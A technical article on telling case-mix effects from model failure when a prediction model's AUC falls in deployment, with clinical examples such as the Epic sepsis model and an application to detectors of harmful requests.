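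In APOE, the model ranked patients much better than its predictions implied. Refitting the model did not change the AUC, which suggests that the inputs had suitable relative weights but predicted death more strongly than in the development data. The model's probabilities were probably not extreme enough in APOE, but a monitoring team would have seen only a large improvement.

The AUC fell below 0.71 in six of the 14 studies. In four of those six, the patients were more varied than in the development data, so case mix should have raised the AUC. In a fifth, PHARMOS, case mix explained only 0.01 of a 0.07 drop. Narrower case mix was the main cause only in the sixth, SLIN. One reason it was rarely the main cause is that the development data came from a trial and already had a fairly narrow case mix. Nieboer and colleagues cite earlier work in which brain-injury models had higher AUCs in observational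 studies than in trials, because the observational studies had wider entry criteria.

Small differences in these figures may be due to chance. The paper gives a confidence interval for the development AUC (0.67 to 0.74) but not for the 14 validation results.

### A failure without a drop

In another of the 14 studies, HIT I, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72. The model-based AUC was 0.77, so the patients were easier to tell apart, but the model performed worse on them than it should have.

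Nieboer and colleagues' simulation, where the AUC stayed at 0.92 while the benchmark rose to 0.96, shows how this can happen. The standard deviation of the only predictor rose from 1 to 1.5, and its true coefficient fell from 3 to 2. The AUC depends on the product of the two, which stayed at 3. The model still uses a coefficient of about 3, so the standard deviation of its log-odds rose from about 3 to about 4.5, which raised the benchmark.

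The permutation test, which is based on the change in a model's AUC, produced both false positives and false negatives on the real data. For SLIN, it rejected the hypothesis that the populations were alike, although the model was working about as expected. For HIT I, its p-value was 0.90, so it gave no warning. It also missed shortfalls of 0.07 in SKB and NABIS.

### Reading the gap the wrong way round

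Even researchers who calculate the benchmark can misread it. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts recovery after a brain haemorrhage. They left out each of 14 studies in turn, built the model on the rest and tested it on the one left out. The AUC in the left-out studies ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for the full data after correction for overfitting.

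Gulati and colleagues correctly attribute the gap between the observed and model-based AUCs to model failure. De Winkel and colleagues attribute it to case mix, but both AUCs come from the same patients, so case mix can't explain the gap.

The choice matters most for the IMASH study, where the observed AUC was 0.52 and the model-based AUC was 0.78. A valid model should have ranked these patients about as well as those in the full data, yet De Winkel and colleagues attribute the drop to case mix. The calibration slope was only 0.10, so the predicted risks had almost no relation to the outcomes.

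De Winkel and colleagues make the opposite mistake with IHAST, a trial of cooling during brain surgery. They blame miscalibration for the drop in AUC from 0.77 to 0.71, although the narrower case mix is enough to explain all of it. All 1,000 IHAST patients were in fairly good condition on arrival, compared with 80% of patients overall, and the model uses that condition as an input. The model-based AUC was 0.68, which is lower than the observed AUC.

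### The Epic sepsis model

In a better-known case, researchers have tested several explanations for a drop but have not measured how much of it came from case mix. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, sells a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

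Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Part of the disagreement was over how to define sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

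*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a second version of the model, released in 2022, against three standard definitions of sepsis in 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital group. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition. The patients and scores were identical, so the whole difference came from the labels. This doesn't show how much of the first version's drop came from the definition, but a difference of 0.09 is large beside the gap of 0.13 between Michigan's result and the bottom of Epic's range.

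Measured performance also depends on when the model makes its predictions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and a model that uses those orders as inputs can appear to predict sepsis when it only reflects the doctor's suspicion. 2 Minute Medicine reports that Kamran and colleagues examined this in 77,582 Michigan patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the first version of the sepsis model did no better than chance when the researchers used only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

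The second version does better on this test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC under the sepsis definition used to train the model when they kept only scores from before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test used in suspected sepsis.

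How researchers combine repeated scores can matter even more. The second version scores each patient every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) first used one score per hospital stay. For patients with sepsis they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. When they instead tested, for each hour of a stay, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. The first method ignores false alarms long before sepsis begins. It also favours the model because most patients without sepsis go home within hours and have little time to get a high score.

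The evidence on case mix is indirect. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters, in which the first version of the Epic sepsis model performed worse where sepsis was more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 for that version and attributes 99.7% of the variation in results to real differences between sites rather than chance.

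The second version shows a similar pattern across the four health systems in the 2026 study:

| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Median stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 5.9% | 39% | 0.9 days |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 7.1% | 44% | 1.25 days |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.7% | 72% | 0.2 days |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 2.2% | 60% | 0.2 days |

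The AUC was higher where most visits were short, and many of those patients were probably easy to recognise as free of sepsis. But each health system had also tuned the model to its own data, and the researchers had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

Dutta and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because all their hospitals used the same trained model. Its AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About 68% of all encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home. Without those patients, the model has to distinguish patients with sepsis from others who are also ill enough to be admitted. This looks like a case-mix effect, although the relation between the inputs and sepsis may also differ among admitted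 patients.

Hard cases cannot fully explain the first version's poor results. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same encounters in 2026, using the same definition of sepsis. The first version had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, lower than the second at every site, so the difference came from the models.

None of these studies reports a model-based AUC, so nobody can say how much of the original fall to 0.63 was due to case mix. The second version's scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities of sepsis, so researchers could not put them straight into the formula.

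## When does the model-based benchmark give the wrong answer?

The model-based AUC is a fair standard only if the model's probabilities were correct in development and a valid model's probabilities would still be correct in deployment. When either condition fails, an analyst can mistake a harmless change in the cases for model failure, or vice versa.

### Probabilities that were wrong from the start

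Many classifiers rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. Distorting the probabilities without changing the order of the cases does not affect the observed AUC, but it can change the benchmark substantially.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated cases whose true log-odds follow a standard normal distribution, and then distorted the predicted risks in 14 ways without changing their order. The observed AUC stayed at 0.740 every time, while the model-based curve usually moved. The simplest distortion, which multiplies every log-odds by the same number, shows how large the effect can be:

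| Predicted log-odds | Prediction for a true risk of 73% | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Apparent model failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 62% | 0.740 | 0.641 | −0.099 |
| Correct | 73% | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |
| Twice the true value | 88% | 0.740 | 0.862 | 0.122 |

In the last row, the owner would find a model failure of 0.122 even if nothing had changed since development. The first row is more dangerous because the AUC of a model with such cautious predictions could fall by almost 0.10 in deployment before it dropped below the benchmark.

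Adding a small constant to every log-odds barely changes the model-based curve, but adding a larger one matters, as the yes/no test example below shows.

An owner can check for this problem before release by calculating both AUCs on development cases held out of training. If the two differ, the owner can recalibrate the model on those cases. Recalibrating on deployment labels would hide the failure that the owner is looking for. For example, van Klaveren and colleagues built a model of death after brain injury on 1,716 patients at European hospitals and applied it to 3,135 patients elsewhere. The model-based AUC was 0.83 and the calibrated version was 0.78, so an owner who used the calibrated version as the benchmark would miss a shortfall of about 0.05.

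### An inflated development AUC

If developers measure the AUC on the same cases they used for training, the result is usually too high. Suppose they report 0.82, but the model would have reached only 0.79 on fresh cases from the same source. If its AUC in deployment is 0.75, the drop appears to be 0.07, but 0.03 of that comes from measuring the AUC on the training cases.

The calculation can assign the false 0.03 to either part of the drop. If the model's probabilities are correct, the benchmark is accurate and the 0.03 counts as a case-mix effect. But an overfitted model usually makes predictions that are too extreme. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, note that the calibration slope of such a model is typically below 1. These extreme predictions make the benchmark too high as well, so some or all of the 0.03 counts as model failure.

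Gulati and colleagues tested heart models whose median slope was only 0.77 even in closely related patients. Some of the loss that they attribute to model failure may therefore come from overfitting that was already present when the models were published.

### Differences the model cannot see

Patients with the same values for a model's predictors can still differ in ways that nobody recorded. *Patterns of External Validity*, a set of simulations that accompanies a textbook on clinical prediction, includes a predictor that the model leaves out. Leaving it out does no harm if it has the same distribution in the development population and the new one. If the new population contains more severe cases on that predictor, the model's probabilities become wrong.

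Selection can also lower the AUC. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk for patients with a recorded warning sign and 20% for everyone else. Among patients without the sign, a quarter have another symptom that the model doesn't use, and their risk is 50%. The rest have a 10% risk, so the average for patients without the sign is 20% and the model is correct.

A hospital now accepts every patient with the warning sign, but accepts the others only if they have the second symptom. With 100 patients in each group, the model-based AUC is 0.708. The true risk is 60% for patients with the warning sign and 50% for the others, so the observed AUC is 0.551. The gap of 0.158 counts as model failure.

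The model's predictions are wrong for this hospital's patients because P(Y|X) has changed for the inputs the model uses. But a patient with a given combination of sign and symptom has the same risk as before. Refitting the model would correct its probabilities but leave the AUC at 0.551. To rank these patients better, the owner would have to start recording the second symptom.

Often you can't tell from the benchmark whether something like this has happened. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used the same nine characteristics of 1,074 patients with the lung disease COPD to build two models, one for any flare-up and one for severe flare-ups, and tested them on 832 patients from another trial. The model for any flare-up ranked the new patients less well than its benchmark implied and generally overestimated their risk. The model for severe flare-ups performed roughly as expected. The first model may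 have failed because the characteristics had different effects in the second trial, or because the patients there differed in something that neither model included.

### When positives become rarer

The benchmark can be wrong even for a model that was perfectly calibrated in development and still recognises each class as well as it did then. Suppose a model uses the result of a yes/no test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and half the cases in the development data were positive. In those data, the risk is 80% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, so the model predicts 0.8 or 0.2, and its AUC is 0.80.

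In deployment, only 10% of cases are positive. Of 1,000 cases, the test flags 80 of the 100 positives and 180 of the 900 negatives. Its sensitivity and specificity are still 80%, so its AUC is still 0.80. The benchmark, however, uses the old probabilities:

- Expected positives: (260 × 0.8) + (740 × 0.2) = 356, when there are really 100
- Expected true-positive rate: 208 / 356 = 58.4%
- Expected false-positive rate: 52 / 644 = 8.1%
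- Model-based AUC: (0.584 + 0.919) / 2 = 0.752

The owner would wrongly conclude both that harder cases had lowered performance by 0.048 and that an improvement in the model had raised it by the same amount.

This kind of change is called label shift: positives become more or less common, but the inputs typical of each class stay the same. To correct for it, the owner adjusts every prediction for the new prevalence. If π₀ is the share of positives in development and π₁ the share in deployment:

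corrected log-odds = original log-odds + log(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) − log(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

Here the adjustment is −2.20, which divides the odds by nine. The predictions become 0.308 and 0.027, the expected number of positives becomes 100, and the model-based AUC returns to 0.80. *Patterns of External Validity* shows the same adjustment in a simulation that keeps all the positives and only half the negatives. This changes only the intercept, which shifts by log(2).

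For π₀, the owner needs the share of positives in the training data, or in the recalibration data if the model was recalibrated. If the developers balanced the classes for training and never recalibrated, that share is 50%, however rare positives were in the original data. Finding π₁ can be difficult when only flagged cases receive labels.

Skipping the correction can hide a real fault. Suppose positives fall to 10% of cases and the test's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, giving an observed AUC of 0.75. The uncorrected benchmark is 0.747, so the whole drop appears to come from case mix. With the correction, the benchmark is 0.80, which shows that the whole drop comes from the test performing worse.

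Correcting the benchmark when there is no label shift is also a mistake. Suppose positives become rarer because fewer cases have the feature that the test detects, while the risks stay at 80% for cases with the feature and 20% for cases without it. If 100 of 1,000 cases have the feature, there are 80 + 180 = 260 positives, and the observed AUC is 0.64, which matches the uncorrected benchmark.

| What has changed | Observed AUC | Uncorrected benchmark | Corrected benchmark |
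|---|---|---|---|
| Positives fall to 10%, each class looks as before | 0.80 | 0.752 | 0.80 |
| Positives fall to 10%, sensitivity falls to 70% | 0.75 | 0.747 | 0.80 |
| Fewer cases have the feature, risks as before | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

In the third row, an owner who applied the correction would find a model failure of 0.06 that doesn't exist.

### Causes and effects

Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives a rule for which change to expect, based on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. The paper defines a shift in case mix as a change in the distribution of the cause, while the process that leads from cause to effect stays the same.

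In prognosis, the inputs usually precede the outcome, as when age and diabetes contribute to later heart disease. A diabetes clinic sees different patients from a general practitioner, but two people with the same risk factors should have the same risk in either place. P(Y|X) stays the same, so a calibrated model remains calibrated, and its AUC changes with the spread of the patients' risks. This is covariate shift, and the ordinary model-based AUC handles it correctly.

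In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the classifier's inputs. For example, a stroke causes the changes seen on a brain scan. A specialist stroke centre has a higher proportion of patients with strokes, but a given stroke should look the same on its scanner. Because the inputs typical of each class stay the same, so do sensitivity, specificity and AUC, but the predicted probabilities become wrong. This is label shift, so the benchmark needs the prevalence correction.

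The inputs and the outcome can also share a cause. Smoking, for example, causes both yellow fingers and lung cancer. If a model predicts cancer from yellow fingers, both its calibration and its AUC can change when smoking becomes less common.

Van Amsterdam's simulation compares a prognostic and a diagnostic model in three settings. The AUCs below follow from the distributions used in the simulation:

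| | Screening | General practice | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis: average risk | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Prognosis: AUC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Diagnosis: prevalence | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Diagnosis: AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The prognostic model's probabilities are correct in all three settings. The average risk is the same in the hospital as in general practice, but the model's AUC is lower in the hospital because the patients' risks are closer together there. The diagnostic model's AUC stays the same, but if its developers trained it in screening, a hospital patient with a predicted risk of 20% has an actual risk of 50%.

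In the prognostic case, a model is only certain to stay calibrated if its predicted probabilities were correct for every kind of input and the new setting contains no unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model that predicts the wrong probabilities for elderly patients will have worse average calibration in settings with more of them.

Van Amsterdam also tested the theory on the Tufts registry of heart models. If the theory is right, AUC should change less between studies for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones. Among 1,170 validations of 342 models, the variance of the relative change in AUC was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models, so a few unusual studies could have a large influence on this result. The registry also had no usable data on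 calibration, so the half of the theory about calibration remains untested.

Van Amsterdam describes experiments in which Fehr and colleagues changed how common the causes of an outcome were. Models that used only those causes stayed calibrated, while models that used effects of the outcome did not.

Real models often fit neither pattern. Many diagnostic models combine symptoms, which the disease causes, with risk factors such as age. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that the spectrum effect appears in reviews of diagnostic tests, where sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

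A prognostic model can also show the pattern expected of a diagnostic one, with a stable AUC but poor calibration. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. Its AUC was 0.708 in development and 0.718 in 100 new patients, but the odds of inflammation in the new patients were about a third of those it predicted. Under the theory, calibration should have been stable, so the two groups may have differed in something the model left out. The evidence that the AUC held is also weak, because its confidence interval ran from 0.576 to 0.831.

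If AUC and calibration both stay the same in a new setting, the setting may resemble the old one. Van Amsterdam argues that it is more reassuring when one changes and the other stays the same, because the model has then been tested on a different mix of cases and performed as a valid model should.

### Which direction fits a detector of harmful requests?

Van Amsterdam's examples are all medical, so applying the theory to a detector takes some judgement. How it applies depends largely on what the label means.

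If "harmful" means that the user intended harm, the outcome comes before the request, because the intention leads the user to write it. Suppose a company bans many malicious users, and the malicious users who remain write the same kinds of request as before. Only the prevalence of harmful requests has changed, so the owner should correct the benchmark for prevalence.

If "harmful" means that a reviewer judged the text to break a policy, the label follows from the text. A new group of users may send more borderline questions about computer security, but the reviewer would label any given question the same way as before. The AUC may then fall while the predicted probabilities remain correct, so the uncorrected benchmark is the right one.

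Both can be true of the same traffic, particularly if reviewers look at a user's history as well as the text. A new coding product can change what people ask about and how many of them mean harm, making it a common cause of both changes. Attackers may also reword their requests to get past the detector. This changes what harmful requests look like, so it is not a case-mix shift in van Amsterdam's sense, and any resulting drop in performance is model failure.

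An owner who is unsure can calculate the benchmark with and without the correction. If the observed AUC is clearly below both, model failure is the more likely explanation. If it lies between them, the owner needs a labelled random sample to see whether the share of harmful requests at each score has stayed the same, or whether the scores that harmful and harmless requests typically receive have. In the example where sensitivity fell to 70%, the observed AUC of 0.75 lies between the benchmarks of 0.747 and 0.80, and a sample would reveal the lower sensitivity.

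### Small validation sets

Even when the benchmark is right, the observed AUC may be too uncertain to compare with it. Snell and colleagues simulated tests of correct models and found that the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was 0.14 wide on average with 100 positives and 100 negatives, and 0.09 wide with 200 of each. A width of 0.05 required at least 700 of each.

These figures are for a model whose log-odds have a standard deviation of 1. They make the usual advice to collect 100 to 200 cases of the rarer class look too lenient for this purpose, since a sample that small could easily produce a gap of 0.05 between the benchmark and the observed AUC by chance. The calibration slope is even harder to measure. With about 50 positives, its confidence interval was more than 0.5 wide in every situation Snell and colleagues tried, so a measured slope of 0.8 would be compatible with an ideal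 slope of 1.

A small sample can also make a faulty model look sound. In the lung-disease study, the calibration test gave a p-value of 0.20 for the model of severe flare-ups, but only 73 of the 832 patients had one, so the test could have missed a moderate fault.

Snell and colleagues recommend choosing the sample size by simulation. The owner assumes a distribution for the model's log-odds in deployment, generates artificial outcomes, and measures how wide the intervals are, then repeats this with larger samples until the intervals are narrow enough. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, this method gave a sample size of 2,430 patients, including 531 with a clot.

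For a given number of positives, the AUC estimate is more precise when positives are rare, because there are many more negatives to compare them with. But at the rate of self-harm content in OpenAI's sample, an owner would need to label about 500,000 random prompts to find 200 positives.

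## How can two populations be matched without trusting the model's probabilities?

Researchers can match the cases themselves, using real labels instead of predicted probabilities. They give some development cases more weight and others less, until the development sample has the same make-up as the deployment data. If the model's performance on the reweighted sample falls to the level seen in deployment, the new mix of cases explains the drop. Any remaining drop comes from model failure or from a difference the researchers didn't match on.

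### How different are the samples?

Before matching two samples, it helps to know how much they differ. Comparing them one characteristic at a time can be inconclusive, because one new sample may differ in its patients and another in how common the disease is. Debray and colleagues therefore fit a membership model, a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient comes from the development sample or the new one. Its inputs include at least the outcome and the original model's predictors. If its AUC is close to 0.5, the samples are almost indistinguishable.

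They propose three steps:

1. Measure how different the samples are, using the membership model and the mean and spread of the original model's log-odds.
2. Measure the original model's AUC and calibration in the new sample.
3. Interpret its performance in light of the differences, and decide whether and how to update it.

A good result in a different sample is better evidence that the model will work elsewhere than a good result in a very similar sample, which shows only that the model's performance is reproducible.

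Their example is a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, from seven patient characteristics and a blood test called D-dimer. They built it on 1,295 primary care patients and tested it on three other samples:

| | Development | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
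| Patients with a clot | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Membership model's AUC | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Diagnostic model's AUC | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Actual odds of a clot relative to predicted odds | 1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

The patients in study 1 closely resembled those in the development sample. The AUC was 0.03 lower than in development, but the two AUCs had standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02, so the difference could be due to chance. But the predicted risks were clearly too high. Case mix is a poor explanation for the overestimated risks because the patients were so similar, and Debray and colleagues recommend correcting the model's intercept.

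Studies 2 and 3 differed much more from the development sample, yet the classifier's AUC rose in both. Its log-odds were more spread out, so the patients should have been easier to tell apart. The membership model's AUC measures how different two samples are, but not whether the new cases are easier or harder to classify.

The membership model uses the outcome as an input, so its AUC reflects more than case mix. It can also rise when the same kinds of patient have a different risk in the two populations.

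Researchers need individual patient records from both samples to fit the membership model, and the original developers may not share theirs. Debray and colleagues suggest reconstructing the development data from published averages and correlations, although this can hide subtle differences.

### From membership to weights

The membership model's output can be turned into a weight for each case. To make the development sample resemble the deployment data, the weight is:

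weight = probability of belonging to deployment / probability of belonging to development

Suppose each sample has 1,000 cases, and one kind of case appears 100 times in development and 300 times in deployment. A case of that kind has a 75% probability of coming from deployment, so each of the 100 development cases gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. If the samples differ in size, every weight changes by the same factor, which cancels out when researchers calculate a weighted average.

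For the AUC, each pair of a positive and a negative case counts in proportion to the product of their weights:

weighted AUC = Σ vᵢvⱼwᵢⱼ / Σ vᵢvⱼ

Here i indexes the positives and j the negatives, vᵢ and vⱼ are their weights, and wᵢⱼ is 1, ½ or 0, as in the model-based AUC.

In the earlier five-group example, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.678 in two scenarios. When the extreme groups disappear, their development cases get a weight of zero and the weighted AUC is 0.678, so case mix explains the whole drop. When the true risks change instead, every group is as common as before, so all the weights are 1, the weighted AUC stays at 0.82, and the whole drop is model failure. The model-based AUC gave the same results, but the weighted AUC would give them even if the model's probabilities had been twice as extreme as they should be.

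Weights can also make the deployment sample resemble the development data. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues (2023) did this in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, where "propensity" means the probability of belonging to one group rather than another. They tested eight models for deep vein thrombosis on 12 data sets. The AUCs varied less between data sets after weighting, so some of the variation came from case mix.

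An earlier summary of the project, in the conference volume *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020* (2021), adds that weighting barely changed the average AUC but made the calibration slopes vary more between data sets. Similar patients therefore had different risks in different places, and the mix of patients had partly hidden this.

Preliminary results in Debray's slides, *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, were more mixed. Case mix explained most of the variation in AUC for a model that used only the D-dimer test, but not for models with two or more predictors.

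The membership model in these slides uses the outcome as well as the predictors, which risks hiding model failure. Suppose 80% of cases with a warning sign were positive in development, but only 50% are in deployment. A flexible membership model that includes the outcome would give those positives a weight of 1.6 and the negatives a weight of 0.4. The weighted share of positives would return to 80%, and the failure would disappear from the results. An owner who wants to separate case mix from failure should leave the outcome out of the membership model.

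### Curved relations and missing cases

De Jong and colleagues found in simulations that weighting gave unbiased AUCs only when the membership model allowed for non-linear relations and the two samples overlapped.

A straight-line membership model can miss a difference in case mix. Suppose 25% of development patients are young, 50% are middle-aged and 25% are old, while in deployment the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The average age is the same in both, so a logistic regression with one coefficient for age gives every patient the same weight. If the classifier performs worse on the young and the old, the resulting drop will look like a failure of the classifier. A membership model that allows a curve would give the young and old development patients a weight of 1.6 and the middle-aged ones 0.4.

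Overlap means that the kinds of case being compared occur in both samples. In the thrombosis data, 10% of the development patients used oral contraceptives, but almost nobody in study 2 did. When Debray and colleagues re-estimated the model on study 2, the coefficient for contraceptive use had a standard error of 58.62, compared with 0.27 in the development data. Weighting cannot make study 2 resemble the development sample in this respect, because study 2 has hardly any contraceptive users to weight.

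Partial overlap is also a problem. Suppose a kind of case makes up 1% of 500 development cases and 20% of deployment cases. Each of the five development cases gets a weight of 20, so together they account for a fifth of the total weight. The weighted sample is only about as informative as 108 unweighted cases, by the usual approximation (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares).

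### Estimating the AUC before labels arrive

Weighting the development cases requires no labels from deployment, so biostatisticians have used it to estimate how a model will perform in a population where outcomes are not yet recorded. *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) applied three such methods to a lung cancer risk model developed on data from a screening trial, to estimate its AUC for a nationally representative sample of Americans.

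Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024) extend the methods to several source studies in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*. They don't assume that the original model is correct. Their three estimates work as follows:

- **Weighting** uses the weighted AUC above, with real labels from the source studies.
- **Outcome modelling** fits a separate model that predicts the label from the inputs in the source studies, then applies it to the deployment cases. The AUC formula is the one for the model-based AUC, but with the separate model's probabilities in place of the original model's.
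- **The doubly robust estimate** combines the two, using the weighted source labels to correct errors in the separate model. In large samples it is right if either the weights or the separate model is right.

The outcome-modelling estimate can correct the model-based AUC when a detector ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities. The detector's owner can fit a second, well-calibrated model and use that model's probabilities in the benchmark, while still ranking the cases by the detector's scores.

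All three estimates assume that P(Y|X) is the same in both populations, so they show what the AUC should be if only the case mix has changed. Once labels arrive from deployment, the owner can compare the observed AUC with the estimate. A lower observed AUC suggests model failure.

The overlap condition is easier to meet with several sources, because each kind of deployment case has to occur in at least one of them, not in all. Using several sources also helps test the assumptions. If the estimates carried over from different studies differ by more than chance would explain, at least one assumption is wrong, though the data can't show which.

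Steingrimsson and colleagues also allow P(Y|X) to change in one simple way, with the odds of a positive label changing by the same factor for every input. If the factor is 2, a risk of 20% becomes 33%. Researchers can't work out the factor from unlabelled cases alone, but they can if they also know the overall prevalence in the target population.

These methods all require researchers to choose which characteristics to match on. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) introduces the term "prediction error modifiers" for the ones that matter, the variables associated with the size of the model's errors. If one of them is distributed differently in the new population and the researchers leave it out, the estimate can be wrong.

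### Splitting a change in loss in two

Machine-learning researchers usually work with loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a correct one, so its average is the error rate. An average over cases is easier to split into parts than an AUC, which depends on pairs of cases.

Suppose a detector receives two kinds of request:

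| Kind of request | Share in development | Share in deployment | Error rate in development | Error rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 10% | 22.5% |

To split the increase of 12.5 percentage points, the owner calculates what the error rate would have been with the deployment mix and the development error rates. That is (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 30%) = 17.5%.

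- Covariate shift: 17.5 − 10 = 7.5 points
- Outcome shift: 22.5 − 17.5 = 5 points

In symbols, let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of input x in development and deployment, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the average losses for that input in each:

change in loss = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] R_P(x) + Σ q(x) [R_Q(x) − R_P(x)]

The first sum is the covariate shift and the second is the outcome shift. The split depends on which change the owner makes first. It also cannot be computed if deployment contains a kind of case that never occurred in development, because R_P(x) then has no value.

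### A split that allows for unfamiliar cases

Cai and colleagues solve this problem by comparing the two relations between case and label only on inputs that are reasonably common in both data sets. They define a shared distribution, in which an input's share is proportional to:

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The shared distribution is zero for any input that is missing from either data set. Going from development to deployment through this distribution splits the performance drop into three terms instead of two.

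For example, suppose a company has closed one product and started supporting a new language. Its detector's error rates are now:

| Kind of request | Share in development | Share in deployment | Share in shared distribution | Error rate in development | Error rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Security questions | 20% | 60% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
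| Closed product | 20% | 0% | 0% | 5% | – |
| New language | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 40% |

The overall error rate is 7% in development and 24% in deployment. On the shared distribution, it is 10% with the development error rates and 15% with the deployment ones. Writing E_P, E_S and E_Q for averages over the development, shared and deployment inputs, the 17-point increase splits like this:

| Term | Formula | In the example | Remedy suggested by Cai and colleagues |
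|---|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar cases | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | 10 − 7 = 3 points | Reweight the existing training data |
| Outcome shift | E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] | 15 − 10 = 5 points | Label new data, or add input features |
| Less familiar cases | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | 24 − 15 = 9 points | Collect and label more of these cases, then retrain |

The boundary between familiar and less familiar cases is partly arbitrary. The share of security questions rises from 20% to 50% in one term and from 50% to 60% in another. Cai and colleagues warn against reading much into how the method divides a given kind of case between these two terms, which are both part of the case-mix effect.

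Real inputs rarely fall into four neat groups, so Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution with a domain classifier. It does the same job as a membership model, but uses only the inputs. The steps are:

1. Pool the development and deployment inputs, and train the domain classifier to predict which data set each one came from. Let π be the predicted probability of deployment.
2. If the data sets are the same size, give each development case a weight of π and each deployment case a weight of 1 − π. Cases that clearly belong to one data set get almost no weight.
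3. Calculate the weighted average loss in each data set. These are the two middle quantities, E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
4. Subtract consecutive averages to get the three terms.

If the data sets differ in size, the owner divides both weights by (1 − α)π + α(1 − π), where α is the share of pooled cases that come from deployment. Suppose the company has 9,000 development cases and 1,000 deployment cases. Without this correction, a security question from development would get seven times the weight of an everyday question, when it should get three times.

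The weights can't become extremely large, which is an advantage over matching one sample fully to the other. The owner still needs labelled cases from both data sets, held out from the classifier's training so that overfitting doesn't look like a shift. The method works for any loss averaged over cases, but not directly for measures such as the F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate.

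### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, where they could create shifts with known causes. They trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, but left education out of its inputs. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated.

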